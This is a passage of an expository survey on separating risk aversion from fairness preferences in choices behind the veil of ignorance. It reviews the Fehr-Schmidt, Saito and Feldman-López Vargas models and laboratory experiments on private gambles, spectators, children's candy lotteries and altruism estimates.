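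In one of Kariv and Zame's counterexamples, two people each care only about how far their own payoff is ahead of another person's. They have the same attitude to gambles over leads, but the second counts every unit of shortfall twice. They give identical answers about private gambles, where neither can fall behind, and about sure distributions, where they only have to rank the gaps. Their answers differ behind the veil of ignorance, where they choose between an equal split and an unequal rule that gives them an even chance of being 80 ahead or 80 behind. The first person is indifferent, because the possible lead and shortfall cancel out. For the second, the unequal rule is worth half of 80 − 160, or −40, so they take the equal split, which is worth 0. Questions about private losses would reveal the difference, because someone who loses money while the other person's payoff is zero falls behind.

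Weak independence excludes people who care about ex ante fairness. Suppose someone would rather have 100 while the other person gets 20 than have 20 while the other person gets 100. Under weak independence, they can't prefer a coin toss between the two distributions to the one that favours them. In *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*, Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026) give necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of link between personal and social choices, and a large majority of their participants chose consistently with it. But in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) point out that a central axiom in an earlier version of that theory rules out seeking ex ante fairness, which 50–60% of their own participants consistently did.

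### Why a fair-minded person may have no single attitude to risk

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove that both kinds of fairness conflict with common assumptions about risk. Their result on ex ante fairness requires only fair coins. In their example, someone likes getting 8 while another person gets 5 at least as much as both getting 7. Now suppose a coin is flipped, and heads gives the chooser 1,000 and the other person nothing. The chooser decides only what tails gives, and might now pick 7 each because heads treats the other person so badly. The independence axiom rules out this switch, since the heads outcome is the same whichever option they pick for tails.

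Their result on ex post fairness is a bigger problem for separating the two motives. Suppose a coin will give Carol 20 on heads and 100 on tails. Frank can choose a gamble that pays him 100 on heads and 20 on tails, or one that does the reverse, and his own odds are the same either way. He prefers to get the 100 on tails, because he and Carol will then always have the same amount. If Carol's payoffs are swapped, he prefers to get it on heads.

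Frank's ranking of his own gambles therefore depends on what Carol gets and when she gets it. Fudenberg and Levine prove that this holds generally. If a person's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which side of the coin has which label, that person cannot both value ex post fairness and rank their own gambles without regard to other people's luck.

A researcher who wants to measure Frank's ρ and subtract it from his choices behind the veil thus has to specify what other people receive while he gambles. In Kariv and Zame's theorem, others receive nothing. Feldman and López Vargas instead pay both people the same amount whatever happens. If Frank's attitude to risk differs between these two situations, estimates of his fairness concern will differ too.

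Fudenberg and Levine also show that the Fehr-Schmidt formula doesn't settle how to handle lotteries. If we apply it to each possible result and average the values, as the calculations for Frank did, the chooser cares only about ex post fairness. If we average the payoffs first and then apply the formula, the chooser cares only about ex ante fairness. The veil gives both people equal chances, so under the unequal rule each has an average payoff of 60, with no gap between them. A chooser who cares only about ex ante fairness therefore takes that rule over 50 each, however large α and β are.

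### Weighing equal chances against equal results

Fudenberg and Levine suggested combining the two calculations, and Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, worked out which axioms lead to this combination. Saito's model values a lottery p at

$$V(p) = \delta\,U(E[x]) + (1-\delta)\,E[U(x)]$$

x lists what each person gets, E is the average over the lottery, and U is the Fehr-Schmidt formula. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the person cares only about the gap between average payoffs, and at 0, only about gaps between actual payoffs.

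Three questions are enough to find α, β and δ. Suppose the chooser always gets 60, and the researcher asks which equal payment to both people would be just as good as each of these:

- The other person gets 100. If the answer is 40 each, α is 0.5.
- The other person gets 20. If the answer is 50 each, β is 0.25.
- A fair coin decides whether the other person gets 100 or 20. The answer would be 45 each with a δ of 0 and 60 each with a δ of 1. An answer of 54 means that δ is 0.6.

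Saito's model also covers people who want the good for themselves. In his example, a man finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or toss a coin with his brother. If his α is larger than his β, he tosses the coin when

$$\delta \ge \frac{1+\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Since δ can't exceed 1, this requires a β of at least 0.5, which is also where he would start sharing money. Even with a β of 0.6 and an α of 1, he needs a δ of at least 0.875. Saito considers these values plausible and cites an experiment in which a quarter of the participants let chance decide whether they or a charity got a euro. But the average β in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis was well below 0.5, so an average person in this model would keep the ticket.

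Applied to the choice behind the veil, the model values the unequal rule at

$$60 - 40\,(1-\delta)(\alpha+\beta)$$

The choice depends only on the product (1 − δ)(α + β). This product is 0.3 both for someone with α + β = 0.75 and δ = 0.6 and for someone with α + β = 0.3 and δ = 0. They make the same choice under every rule for two people with equal chances, although the first dislikes a gap that is certain to occur much more than the second does.

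The product also shows where Kariv and Zame's method goes wrong. A risk-neutral person with an α of 0, a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.6 has a product of 0.2, below the 0.25 needed for the equal split, so they choose the unequal rule. The method uses this person's choices over private gambles and sure distributions, and it predicts the equal split.

Saito's model also has a large gap. If α and β are both zero, the person maximises their average payoff, so the model can't represent Carol. Feldman and López Vargas object that even in more flexible versions of the model, people who care more about ex ante fairness are more tolerant of risk, a pattern they didn't find in their data.

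### The questions that are needed

Feldman and López Vargas propose a model in which caution, altruism and both kinds of fairness can vary separately. They also define ex ante fairness more strictly than Saito does, by comparing the whole range of results each person faces. Suppose one person gets a certain 60 and another has an even chance of 100 or 20. There is no ex ante inequality in Saito's model because the average payoffs are equal, but there is in Feldman and López Vargas's model because the risks differ.

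Their experiment uses four kinds of question to identify everything in the model. With the amounts used so far, the questions would look like this:

| What the chooser decides | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether to take 100 and leave the other person 20, or take 50 each | Altruism and dislike of a certain gap |
| Whether to take 50 each, or a coin toss that pays both people 100 or both 20 | Attitude to risk |
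| Whether to take 50 each, or a coin toss that pays one person 100 and the other 20 | Attitude to risk, altruism and ex post fairness |
| How likely to make "100 for me, 20 for you" rather than the reverse | All of these and ex ante fairness |

The two questions with a coin toss expose the chooser to the same private risk. If someone takes the coin toss when both people share the same luck but refuses it when their luck is opposite, the reason must be the likely gap between the two people. The shared-luck question is an imperfect measure of private caution because the chooser also gambles with the other person's money. Someone who agrees with Buchak that we should be more careful on a stranger's behalf would look more cautious here than when choosing only for themselves. Adding a private gamble would show whether this happens.

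A choice behind the veil with two people and equal chances is the same as the question in which one person gets 100 and the other 20, so it provides only one of the four kinds of answer.

Maximin choices show how misleading the veil can be on its own. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a risk-neutral chooser values a rule that pays H to one person and L to the other, with H the larger share, at

$$L + \tfrac{1}{2}(H-L)(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

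If α and β add up to 1, the second term disappears, and the chooser ranks every rule by what the worse-off person gets. This is maximin, even though the chooser has no risk aversion. The average α and β in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis add up to about 0.8, so a sum of 1 isn't extreme. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* concludes more generally that maximin choices fit any degree of risk aversion if the desire for equality is strong enough. Harsanyi's charge of extreme risk aversion therefore doesn't apply to every real person who chooses by maximin.

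Researchers can separate the two motives by asking about many different rules behind the veil, if they assume that caution follows the formula for ρ and fairness follows the Fehr-Schmidt formula. This is possible because the two formulas produce different patterns of choices. But they can't tell from the answers whether those assumptions are right.

Suppose that Alma is risk neutral about her own money but cares about the other person's share as much as her own. She ranks sure distributions by

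$$x^{0.2} + y^{0.2}$$

where x is her share and y is the other person's. This favours equality when the total is fixed. Her selfish equivalent for any distribution is this sum raised to the fifth power, and it stays the same if she and the other person swap places. Behind the veil, she therefore ranks rules by the same sum. So does a completely selfish person with a ρ of 0.8, for whom each term is the utility of one of the two places they might get, up to a constant factor.

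As long as each rule's result is certain and the two people have equal chances of each place, Alma and the selfish person will agree on every choice, however many such questions they are asked. One private question can tell them apart. If each is offered either 50 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 20, and nobody else receives anything, Alma takes the gamble and the selfish person takes the 50.

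## Experiments that pair a private gamble with a shared distribution

Several laboratory experiments are based on a private question like the one that separates Alma from the selfish person. They use real money, and most let participants choose from a range of divisions instead of just two.

### The same amounts, alone and with a partner

In the version by Heufer and colleagues, a participant might have a budget of 110 units to split between a high amount and a low one. Each unit she adds to the low amount takes two from the high one. She could choose 110 and 0, 90 and 10, 50 and 30, just under 37 each, or anything in between.

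She faces this budget twice:

- When she chooses alone, a fair coin decides whether she gets the high amount or the low one. Nobody gets the other amount.
- When she chooses behind the veil, the coin decides whether she gets the high amount and an anonymous partner gets the low one, or the reverse.

The participant's own prospects are the same in both tasks, so her private choice is the benchmark for her caution. If she picks 90 and 10 when alone but 50 and 30 behind the veil, the experimenter attributes the extra 20 units for the low position to a preference for equality. The experimenter would attribute a change in the other direction to a wish for a larger total.

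This design works well only if making the amounts more equal reduces their total. If a participant could move units one for one, any risk aversion would lead her to choose equal amounts in the private gamble, and a concern for equality could not make her choice in the shared distribution any more equal. If she has to give up two units of the larger amount to add one to the smaller, a participant with Carol's ρ of 1 chooses 55 and 27.5 in the private gamble, so her choice in the shared distribution can be either more or less equal than that.

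### Comparing averages

Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch used a single budget in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*. In November 2005, 167 students at the University of Mannheim each divided 12 euros between a high and a low position. They could move only whole euros, and each euro moved lost half its value, so the most equal division was 4 euros each. All 167 made a private choice. In addition, 131 chose behind the veil, and the other 36 chose as someone who already held the high position. She paid everyone for both decisions.

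Students who knew that they held the high position gave up 1.6 euros of it on average. Those behind the veil gave up 3.5, which looks like a large increase in fairness. But the average was 3.1 in the private task, where nobody else was involved. The figures for men and women look quite different:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average moved when alone (euros) | 2.72 | 3.69 |
| Average moved behind the veil (euros) | 2.81 | 5.00 |
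| Moved more behind the veil than when alone | 24% | 60% |
| Moved the same | 53% | 22.5% |
| Moved less behind the veil | 23% | 17.5% |

Schildberg-Hörisch concluded that men chose more equal divisions mostly as insurance, while women also cared about equality. The evidence for a difference between the sexes is weaker than this suggests. Only 40 women chose behind the veil. The change between tasks was statistically significant for women but not for men, which doesn't show that the gap between men and women was significant. In her regression, that gap is 1.3 euros, with a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. These results come from her 2008 working paper. The abstract of the published article (2010) refers to "many subjects" without mentioning sex.

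Her data also bear on Harsanyi's charge that maximin requires extreme risk aversion. Behind the veil, 18 of the 131 students chose 4 euros each. Fourteen of them had not fully insured themselves when alone, so their caution can't explain the choice. A selfish person didn't need infinite risk aversion to choose equal amounts in this experiment, because students could move only whole euros. A ρ of just under 4 was enough to prefer 4 each to 5 and 3.50. Even so, only 7 of the 167 chose equal amounts in the private task.

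Frignani and Ponti (2011) came to a different conclusion in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*. They divided 192 students at the University of Alicante into three groups. In each of 24 rounds, every student picked one of four pairs of amounts. In the first group, 72 students knew who would get the larger amount. Another 72 chose behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing who would get it, and the remaining 48 chose private lotteries. Students earned about 12 euros on average.

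Frignani and Ponti assumed that people value a lottery at its average minus γ (gamma) times its standard deviation. With two equally likely amounts, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so an even chance of 100 or 20 is worth

$$60 - 40\gamma$$

This is the same expression as for Frank's choice, with γ in place of α + β. In this model, caution and a dislike of gaps have the same effect behind the veil, so only a comparison between groups can separate them.

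The estimate of γ was 0.316 for private lotteries and 0.347 behind the veil. With these estimates, the chance of 100 or 20 in the earlier example is worth 47.4 as a private lottery and 46.1 behind the veil, so the typical student would take a certain 50 in both cases. The two estimates did not differ significantly, and Frignani and Ponti concluded that choices behind the veil mostly reflect risk aversion. Given the standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.07, so Frignani and Ponti could have missed a small average concern for equality but not a large one.

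This result is more puzzling when compared with that of the students who knew their positions. They faced no risk about who would get the larger amount, so their γ of 0.267 measures a dislike of gaps. If the same dislike had added to caution behind the veil, γ would have been about 0.58 there instead of 0.35. Perhaps the equal chances behind the veil already satisfied some of the students' concern for fairness, as Saito's model allows. Or some people may have become more egalitarian behind the veil while others became less so.

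### How opposite motives cancel out

Comparing averages can hide individual changes that cancel out. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 give the low position 10 units more behind the veil than when alone, 30 give it 10 units less, and 40 don't change. The average change is zero, so a researcher who compares averages would conclude that only caution matters. The men in Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment came close to this pattern. Their two averages differed by less than 0.1 euros, but nearly half of them changed their choice, about as many in each direction.

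Frignani and Ponti could not have seen such changes because no student in their experiment did more than one task. They did find that the estimates of γ for individual students were distributed similarly behind the veil and in private lotteries. This is weak evidence against strong opposite motives, which would normally spread people's choices further apart. But the spread could also stay the same if the most cautious people were the most willing to accept inequality.

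Comparing each person's own choices removes the large differences in caution between people, which otherwise make a small social preference hard to detect. When Schildberg-Hörisch compared all the private choices with all the choices behind the veil, the difference had a p-value of 0.20. When she compared the two choices of each of the 131 students who had made both, the p-value fell to 0.04. If each person makes many choices, a researcher can also work out in which direction each person's choices shift behind the veil.

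Heufer and colleagues collected enough choices to do this. They gave 92 students at Xiamen University forty budgets, which combined eight sizes from 50 to 260 units with five prices of equality from one to five. Each student faced every budget twice, once for themselves alone and once behind the veil, and half of the sessions began with the veil. Each student was paid for one of the eighty decisions and received about 10 dollars on average, including a fee for turning up. The detailed results below come from the July 2022 working paper. The article published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in October 2025 reports the same main finding, that people fall into distinct social types unrelated to their risk preferences.

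On average, students put 30.3 units in the low position behind the veil and 30.4 when alone. But 24 of the 92 put reliably more there behind the veil, 17 put reliably less, and 51 showed no reliable difference. Chance alone would produce about five reliable differences at the 5% level that Heufer and colleagues used, far fewer than the 41 observed.

### Ranking two utility functions for the same person

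An average over forty budgets can still hide that a person favours equality when it reduces the total only a little, but the larger total when equality would reduce it a lot. Heufer and colleagues therefore also infer two utility functions for each student, one from their private choices and one from their choices behind the veil, and test which is more *concave*, or more sharply curved.

The comparison uses *revealed preference*, the idea that someone who picks one pair of amounts from a budget likes it at least as much as any other pair the budget allowed. It doesn't assume any formula for utility. Suppose a student with 110 units picks 50 and 30 when alone, and 90 and 10 behind the veil, and both pairs were available each time. When alone, she gave up an average of 50 for a safer average of 40, but behind the veil she took the higher average despite the larger gap. Her private utility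 function is therefore more concave than the one behind the veil, which is a sign of a preference for efficiency (a larger total). The opposite pattern is a sign of a preference for equality.

Heufer and colleagues check all eighty choices for such signs, including those that link choices from different budgets. A student who shows signs of only one kind is equity preferring or efficiency preferring, depending on the kind. If there are signs of both kinds, the two functions differ but can't be ranked, and if there are none, the functions are indistinguishable.

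| Error allowed | Equity preferring | Efficiency preferring | Can't be ranked | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 (33%) | 26 (28%) | 20 (22%) | 16 (17%) |
| 2.5% of the budget | 16 (17%) | 22 (24%) | 7 (8%) | 47 (51%) |
| 5% of the budget | 13 (14%) | 13 (14%) | 1 (1%) | 65 (71%) |

The top row counts every mistake as a real preference, so its count of students with distinct social preferences is probably too high. When Heufer and colleagues treat differences worth up to 5% of the budget as possible mistakes, only 27 students have distinguishable utility functions. Another correction, which loosens a budget only where a student's choices contradict each other, leaves 51 at the same tolerance. The share of people with a social preference is therefore uncertain, but both directions remain well represented under either correction.

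Heufer and colleagues also fitted the formula for ρ to the choices of 64 students, leaving out those whose choices were too inconsistent or varied too little. The median ρ was 1.04 when alone and 1.16 behind the veil. For 16 students, ρ was significantly higher behind the veil, and for 10 it was significantly lower. Most students also chose as though the high amount were more likely than the low one. Once the model allows for this optimism, 11 students have a significantly higher ρ behind the veil and 9 a significantly lower one. (The working paper's introduction describes both of these groups as favouring equality, but its detailed results show that the nine favour efficiency.)

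Heufer and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the three social types followed the same pattern in their private choices, with a p-value of 0.16 for the groups based on averages and 0.11 for those based on concavity. If the two traits are unrelated, knowing that Carol is cautious doesn't help predict whether she shares Frank's concern for equality. But 92 students are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

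Schildberg-Hörisch did find that students who moved less money behind the veil than when alone were much more risk-averse than those who moved more. But noise alone could produce this pattern. Someone who happens to move an unusually large sum in their only private choice looks very cautious, and will probably move less the next time, with or without a partner.

### Mistakes and changes during the session

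With only one choice per task, a student who wavers between moving 3 and 4 euros can easily appear to have a social preference, so Schildberg-Hörisch's percentages are rougher than the forty-budget results. Heufer and colleagues' students were also fairly consistent within each task. On average, all of a student's choices in one task fit some utility function if 4% or 5% of the budget is treated as wasted, compared with 20% for simulated students who chose at random.

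Order effects are harder to rule out. Neither experiment found a significant average difference between people who did the private task first and those who did it second, but comparing averages can hide opposite changes in individuals. The students in Heufer and colleagues' experiment finished all forty rounds of one task before starting the other. If some grew bolder during the session and others more careful, the changes would cancel out in the average, while each of those students would seem to have a social preference.

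A control group that did the private task twice would show how many people appear to change type when no partner is involved. None of these experiments had one, so we don't know how many of the 41 reliable differences reflect a change of mood or strategy.

The tasks also differed in smaller ways. Schildberg-Hörisch's instructions described the private task as a roll of a die and the veil task as a choice for participants A and B. In Heufer and colleagues' experiment, a choice behind the veil was only half as likely to count as a private one, because the computer carried out the choice of one of the two partners. Neither difference should matter to someone who follows expected utility theory, but either could affect how carefully people choose.

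### Whether "efficiency preferring" means wanting a larger total

The difference between a person's choices in the two tasks measures only the net effect of their concerns for equality and for the total. Someone who cares strongly about both may choose the same division in each task and look completely selfish. Varying how much of the total must be given up for equality helps separate the two concerns.

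In Heufer and colleagues' regression, the students who gave more behind the veil were willing to pay for equality, but less so as its price rose, as expected. With an average-sized budget, they gave the low position roughly 9 extra units when the price was one and about 2 when it was five.

The choices of the students classed as efficiency preferring are harder to explain. The same regression implies that they gave the low position about 16 units less behind the veil when the price was one, but only about 1 unit less when it was five. At a price of one, the total is the same however they divide it, so wanting a larger total gives them no reason to reduce the low amount.

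Part of this may be an artefact of the regression, which fits a straight line to the effect of the price, although at high prices the students already put so little in the low position that they had little left to remove. But some students may also mind a bad draw less when somebody else gets the good one. This form of altruism would make an unequal division behind the veil less unpleasant than the same gamble taken alone. Asking the same people about sure distributions, as Zame and colleagues did, would help to distinguish this altruism from a concern for the total.

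### Responsibility for the partner's risk

Someone who chooses behind the veil is gambling with their partner's money as well as their own. They may choose more equal amounts to avoid exposing their partner to risk, even if they don't object to inequality.

A chooser who also cares about the partner's risk will make the same choice if she applies her own attitude to risk to both of them. The partner has the same even chance of the same two amounts, so the division that is best for the chooser is also best for the partner. Her choice changes only if she is more or less cautious for the partner than for herself. Buchak thinks we ought to be more cautious for others, and an experimenter would mistake such caution for inequality aversion.

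Schildberg-Hörisch also tested whether people try to respect their partner's attitude to risk. If they do, those who think themselves more cautious than most people should move less money behind the veil than when alone. She asked students how their private choice compared with the average student's, but their answers did not predict how their choices differed between the tasks.

Heufer and colleagues reply to the objection by citing experiments in which people chose lotteries for themselves alone and then for themselves and a partner, who received the same result. Most of these found no difference in risk aversion when people could only gain money. Two meta-analyses also give some support. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between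 choices for oneself and for others. The other, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found more caution for others when losses were possible but no significant difference when people could only gain, and the experiments with a veil involve only gains.

A newer experiment makes this less reassuring. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) tested 300 American adults using two methods. In the usual method, participants choose between a safe and a risky payment for someone else at no cost to themselves, and most seemed more cautious for themselves than for the other person. In the second method, whatever the other person received came out of the chooser's own payment. The most common pattern was then to be more cautious for the other person, even though nobody could lose money. Choices behind the veil also affect the chooser's own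 payment, so the second method may be the better guide to them.

The reviews' averages also don't rule out that responsibility plays a part in the individual types that Heufer and colleagues found. If some people are more cautious for others and some are bolder, the average difference will be close to zero, as it was between the private task and the veil. Fewer than 13% of Agranov and colleagues' participants had similar attitudes to risk for themselves and for the other person under the usual method, and just over 30% did under the costly method. So some of the students who looked equity preferring may have been protecting their partner from risk, and some who looked efficiency preferring may have been bolder with their partner's money than with their own.

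People may also choose a sure gain for someone else because they expect blame if a gamble goes badly, as *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* suggests. Such blame is less of a worry in these experiments because the partners are anonymous.

### Keeping everyone's risk the same

One way to avoid the problem is to vary how people's outcomes are linked while keeping each person's odds the same. *Inequality aversion versus risk aversion* (Kroll and Davidovitz, 2003) did this with children, some from kibbutzim and some from the city. The working-paper version, *Choices in Egalitarian Distribution* (1999), reports on 211 eight-year-olds who could win candy bars.

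The children chose between two ways of throwing a die. With a common throw, the experimenter would throw once and everybody in the group would get the same prize. With separate throws, the experimenter would throw once for each child. An odd number always earned one bar, while an even number earned more. Each child secretly wrote down a choice, and the majority decided for the group.

If the prizes are the same, a child who chooses for the whole group exposes every member to the same odds either way. Neither caution about their own prize nor concern about each other child's risk can explain a preference for the common throw. Kroll and Davidovitz also offered some groups a higher or lower prize for the common throw:

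| Bars for an even number (common throw, separate throws) | Chose common throw | Chose separate throws | Didn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| 4, 4 | 46 | 29 | 10 |
| 3, 4 | 21 | 32 | 16 |

Kroll and Davidovitz concluded that the children preferred equality but would not give anything up for it. The evidence for that preference is itself weak. Only the groups in the middle row faced the same prizes for both methods, and in those groups 46 children chose the common throw and 29 chose separate ones. The reported significance test compares all three answers with random choice, so its result can be significant partly because few children were indifferent. If we count only the 75 children who had a preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

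The other two rows are difficult to interpret. In the bottom row, 21 of the 69 children (30%) chose the common throw although it offered less. Selfish caution can't explain this, because a chance of three bars or one is never better than the same chance of four or one. But in the top row, 18 of the 57 children (32%) gave up just as much to have separate throws. The two groups may have had opposite attitudes to equality, or some children may have misunderstood the game or liked the idea of having their own throw.

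With a common throw, everyone can also get a bad result at once, so someone who worries about the group's total could prefer separate throws even if they dislike inequality. This design holds each person's risk constant, but not the group's.

Later experiments of this kind had mixed results. Davidovitz and Kroll (2004), in *On the Attitude Towards Inequality*, found inequality aversion only among people with middle incomes. In *Risk level and inequality preference* (2008), Davidovitz found that participants preferred separate gambles when the risk was low or medium, and a common gamble only when it was high. This pattern would make sense if people liked having separate gambles but disliked large payoff gaps, since the possible gap grows with the risk. The Fehr-Schmidt formula alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it predicts that anyone with a positive α or β will prefer the common gamble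 at every level of risk.

Feldman and López Vargas's questions about shared and opposite luck apply the same idea to two people. The partner's odds are the same in both, so responsibility for the partner's risk should affect both choices equally. They found that most participants adjusted their attitude to risk because of the gap a gamble could leave between the two people. This is better evidence of concern for ex post fairness than a comparison between a private gamble and a choice behind the veil.

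## Experiments that remove the chooser's own stake or estimate both attitudes together

In the experiments described so far, the chooser's own prize depended on the decision. Researchers can avoid this by having an impartial spectator divide money among other people. The spectator receives a fixed payment, so she has no reason to insure herself.

Suppose Carol is the spectator and must choose between giving two strangers 50 each and giving one 100 and the other 20. Her own payment is fixed, so fear of getting the 20 can't affect her choice. But she could still pick 50 each without objecting to the gap itself, if she thinks, like Harsanyi's observer, that an extra unit does more good for someone with 20 than for someone with 100.

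### What a spectator's choice still contains

Spectators can be generous without giving up any money of their own. Agranov and colleagues found that about 20% of their participants would take almost any payment for themselves, however small or unlikely, over a benefit to another person. When the same people made choices on someone else's behalf that didn't affect their own payment, they answered much like everyone else. A spectator experiment therefore can't distinguish people who would give up money for a fair result from people who would choose one only when it costs them nothing. This is a serious problem for predicting what people will give up, but a smaller one for learning what they think is just.

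A spectator may also worry about the risks other people face. Cettolin and Riedl (2016) studied this in *Justice under Uncertainty*. Two participants earned a sum together in a task designed to make them equally deserving, and a third, the spectator, divided it between them. One of the two received exactly the amount the spectator allotted. Chance could raise or lower the other's payment, but on average it equaled the amount allotted.

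Suppose the sum is 100 and a coin toss either doubles the second person's share or wipes it out. If both recipients have a ρ of 0.5, four reasonable aims lead to three different divisions:

| Spectator's aim | Share with no risk | Share subject to the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average amounts | 50 | 50 |
| Equal expected utilities | 33 | 67 |
| Largest total of expected utilities | 67 | 33 |
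| Smallest average gap between final amounts | 67 | 33 |

Someone who wants equal expected utilities gives the second person more to compensate for the risk, while someone who wants the largest total utility gives that person less, because money does less good when a coin toss might destroy it. In this example, a utilitarian and a spectator who dislikes gaps choose the same division, so we can't always infer people's motives from their choices, even when they have nothing at stake.

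When neither recipient faced any risk, almost all spectators divided the money equally. When one recipient faced risk, choices varied widely, and spectators tended to give that person less as the risk grew. A majority chose in line with some form of equality before the draw, but the utilitarian aim and equality of final amounts also had considerable support. Spectators therefore disagreed about what should be equal, which their choices without risk had not shown.

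Spectators also care how people came to face a risk. *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) describes an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which participants chose between a safe sum and an even chance of 800 Norwegian kroner or nothing. Spectators then divided the total earnings of each pair. They split the money equally in more than 40% of cases when both people had gambled and only one had won, but in only about 15% when an unlucky gambler was paired with someone who had played safe. Many spectators seem to accept inequality that results from a person's own decision to take a risk. Neither Frank's α and β nor Carol's ρ can represent that view.

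### Fairness models fitted to certain payoffs

Experimenters can also remove risk from the choice while keeping the chooser's own money at stake. People then divide sums that are certain, and researchers fit a formula, such as Fehr-Schmidt, to their decisions.

The economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed that people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. This is hard to distinguish from Frank's dislike of gaps when there are two people, but the two models can predict different choices when there are three. Suppose the chooser gets 50 and the other two get either 50 each or 90 and 10. The chooser has a third of the total both times, so someone who fits the Bolton-Ockenfels model is indifferent. Frank prefers 50 each because he compares himself with each of the others separately.

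Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed that people weigh their own payoff against the total and the smallest payoff in the group. Their model differs from Fehr and Schmidt's when the chooser has less than the other person. If Frank has Fehr-Schmidt preferences and a payoff of 20, he would rather the other person had 20 than 100. Someone with Charness-Rabin preferences and the same payoff would rather the other person had 100, because that raises the total without lowering anyone's payoff.

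Behind the veil, this person can still pick 50 each over 100 and 20. Suppose they give half the weight to their own average payoff and divide the other half between the smallest payoff and the total. They will choose the equal split if more than 60% of that other half goes to the smallest payoff. A single choice behind the veil therefore can't distinguish between the three models either.

James Andreoni and John Miller used a different approach, which Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and colleagues later extended. Their participants divided budgets between themselves and another person, and the price of giving varied. Researchers usually describe the answers with the formula

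$$U = \left[(1-w)\,x^{k} + w\,y^{k}\right]^{1/k}$$

Here x is the chooser's payoff, y is the other person's, and w is the weight on the other person. The number k describes how the chooser trades equality against the total. If k is 1, only the weighted total matters, and as k falls without limit, the rule approaches maximin. People with a negative k spend a larger share of the budget on the other person when giving becomes more expensive, which suggests that they care more about equality than about the total. Alma's preferences fit this formula with w = 0.5 and k = 0.2.

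Varying the price separates w from k, which a single division cannot do. According to Fehr and Charness, Andreoni and Miller classed 47% of their 176 students as selfish, 30% as egalitarian and 22% as utilitarian. But only 43% fitted a type exactly, and the researchers assigned the rest to the nearest one.

Later experiments by Fisman, Kariv and colleagues, with 50 budgets per person, found large differences between students and other adults:

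| Participants | Close to selfish | Negative k |
|---|---|---|
| 148 Berkeley students | 40% | 37% |
| 208 Yale law students | 32% | 20% |
| 309 American adults under 40 | 16% | 47% |
| 693 American adults over 40 | 16% | 57% |

The experiments in Mannheim, Alicante and Xiamen all used students, so they may have underestimated how much the wider population cares about equality.

These budgets never let a participant lower both payoffs at once, so they can't show whether someone would pay to bring down a person who is ahead of them. Andreoni and Miller did offer such choices to 34 students, and 8 of them reduced both payoffs to narrow the gap. The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer developed a more systematic method, the *equality-equivalence test*, in which people choose between an equal division and a series of unequal ones, with separate lists for being ahead and being behind. Fehr and Charness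 report that in student samples, between 28% and 48% were altruistic, meaning that they would pay to raise the other person's payoff whether ahead or behind. Only 7% to 12% were inequality averse in both positions, like Frank.

More than a tenth of students could still choose equality behind the veil out of fairness. Someone with an α of −0.1 and a β of 0.4 is glad when a person who is already ahead gains more, but their α and β add up to 0.3, which is enough for them to choose the equal split. We therefore can't tell from a choice behind the veil whether someone is an altruist or dislikes inequality.

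### How an assumption about curvature changes the altruism estimate

Removing the lottery from the choice does not remove the curvature of utility. Suppose Nora has 20 dollars and gives 4 of them to a stranger. She may care about the stranger, or she may have little use for her last few dollars. Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, write her utility as

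$$(1-w)\,\frac{s^{1-\rho_s}}{1-\rho_s} + w\,\frac{o^{1-\rho_o}}{1-\rho_o}$$

where s is what she keeps and o is what the other person gets. Each amount has its own curvature. She gives until one more dollar would add as much to the first term as to the second, which means that

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{o^{\rho_o}}{s^{\rho_s}}$$

With s = 16 and o = 4, the weight that a researcher infers depends entirely on the curvatures they assume:

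| Curvature for her own money | Curvature for the other's money | Inferred weight on the other person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

If the researcher assumes that Nora is risk neutral about both amounts, Nora appears to value the stranger's money as much as her own, although she kept four fifths of the total. This is because, when the stranger receives exactly what she gives up, a person with linear utility for both amounts would divide the money only if she were indifferent to how it was split. Most researchers allow for some curvature in utility, but they assume it is the same for both people's money.

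Gauriot and colleagues used simulated data to test the common assumption that people have the same curvature for their own money and the other person's. They gave 30 artificial men and 30 artificial women the same w of 0.5 and the same curvature of 0.6 for the other person's money. The curvature for their own money, ρ, was 0.1 for the men and 0.9 for the women. A researcher who made the assumption would estimate w at 0.22 for the men and 0.69 for the women, and would report a significant difference in altruism every time. In another simulation, people who received 20 dollars before the experiment had an estimated w of 0.62 instead of 0.5, because the researcher ignored that money.

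The simulation slightly oversimplifies the problem. When two curvatures differ, w depends on the unit of money, and giving two groups the same w doesn't make them equally generous. With 30 units each, one of these women would value another unit for her partner 2.8 times as much as one for herself, while one of the men would value another unit for himself 5.5 times as much as one for his partner. This difference in behaviour is real, but the researcher is wrong to attribute it entirely to altruism. A safer conclusion is that researchers should not compare altruism between groups without also measuring curvature.

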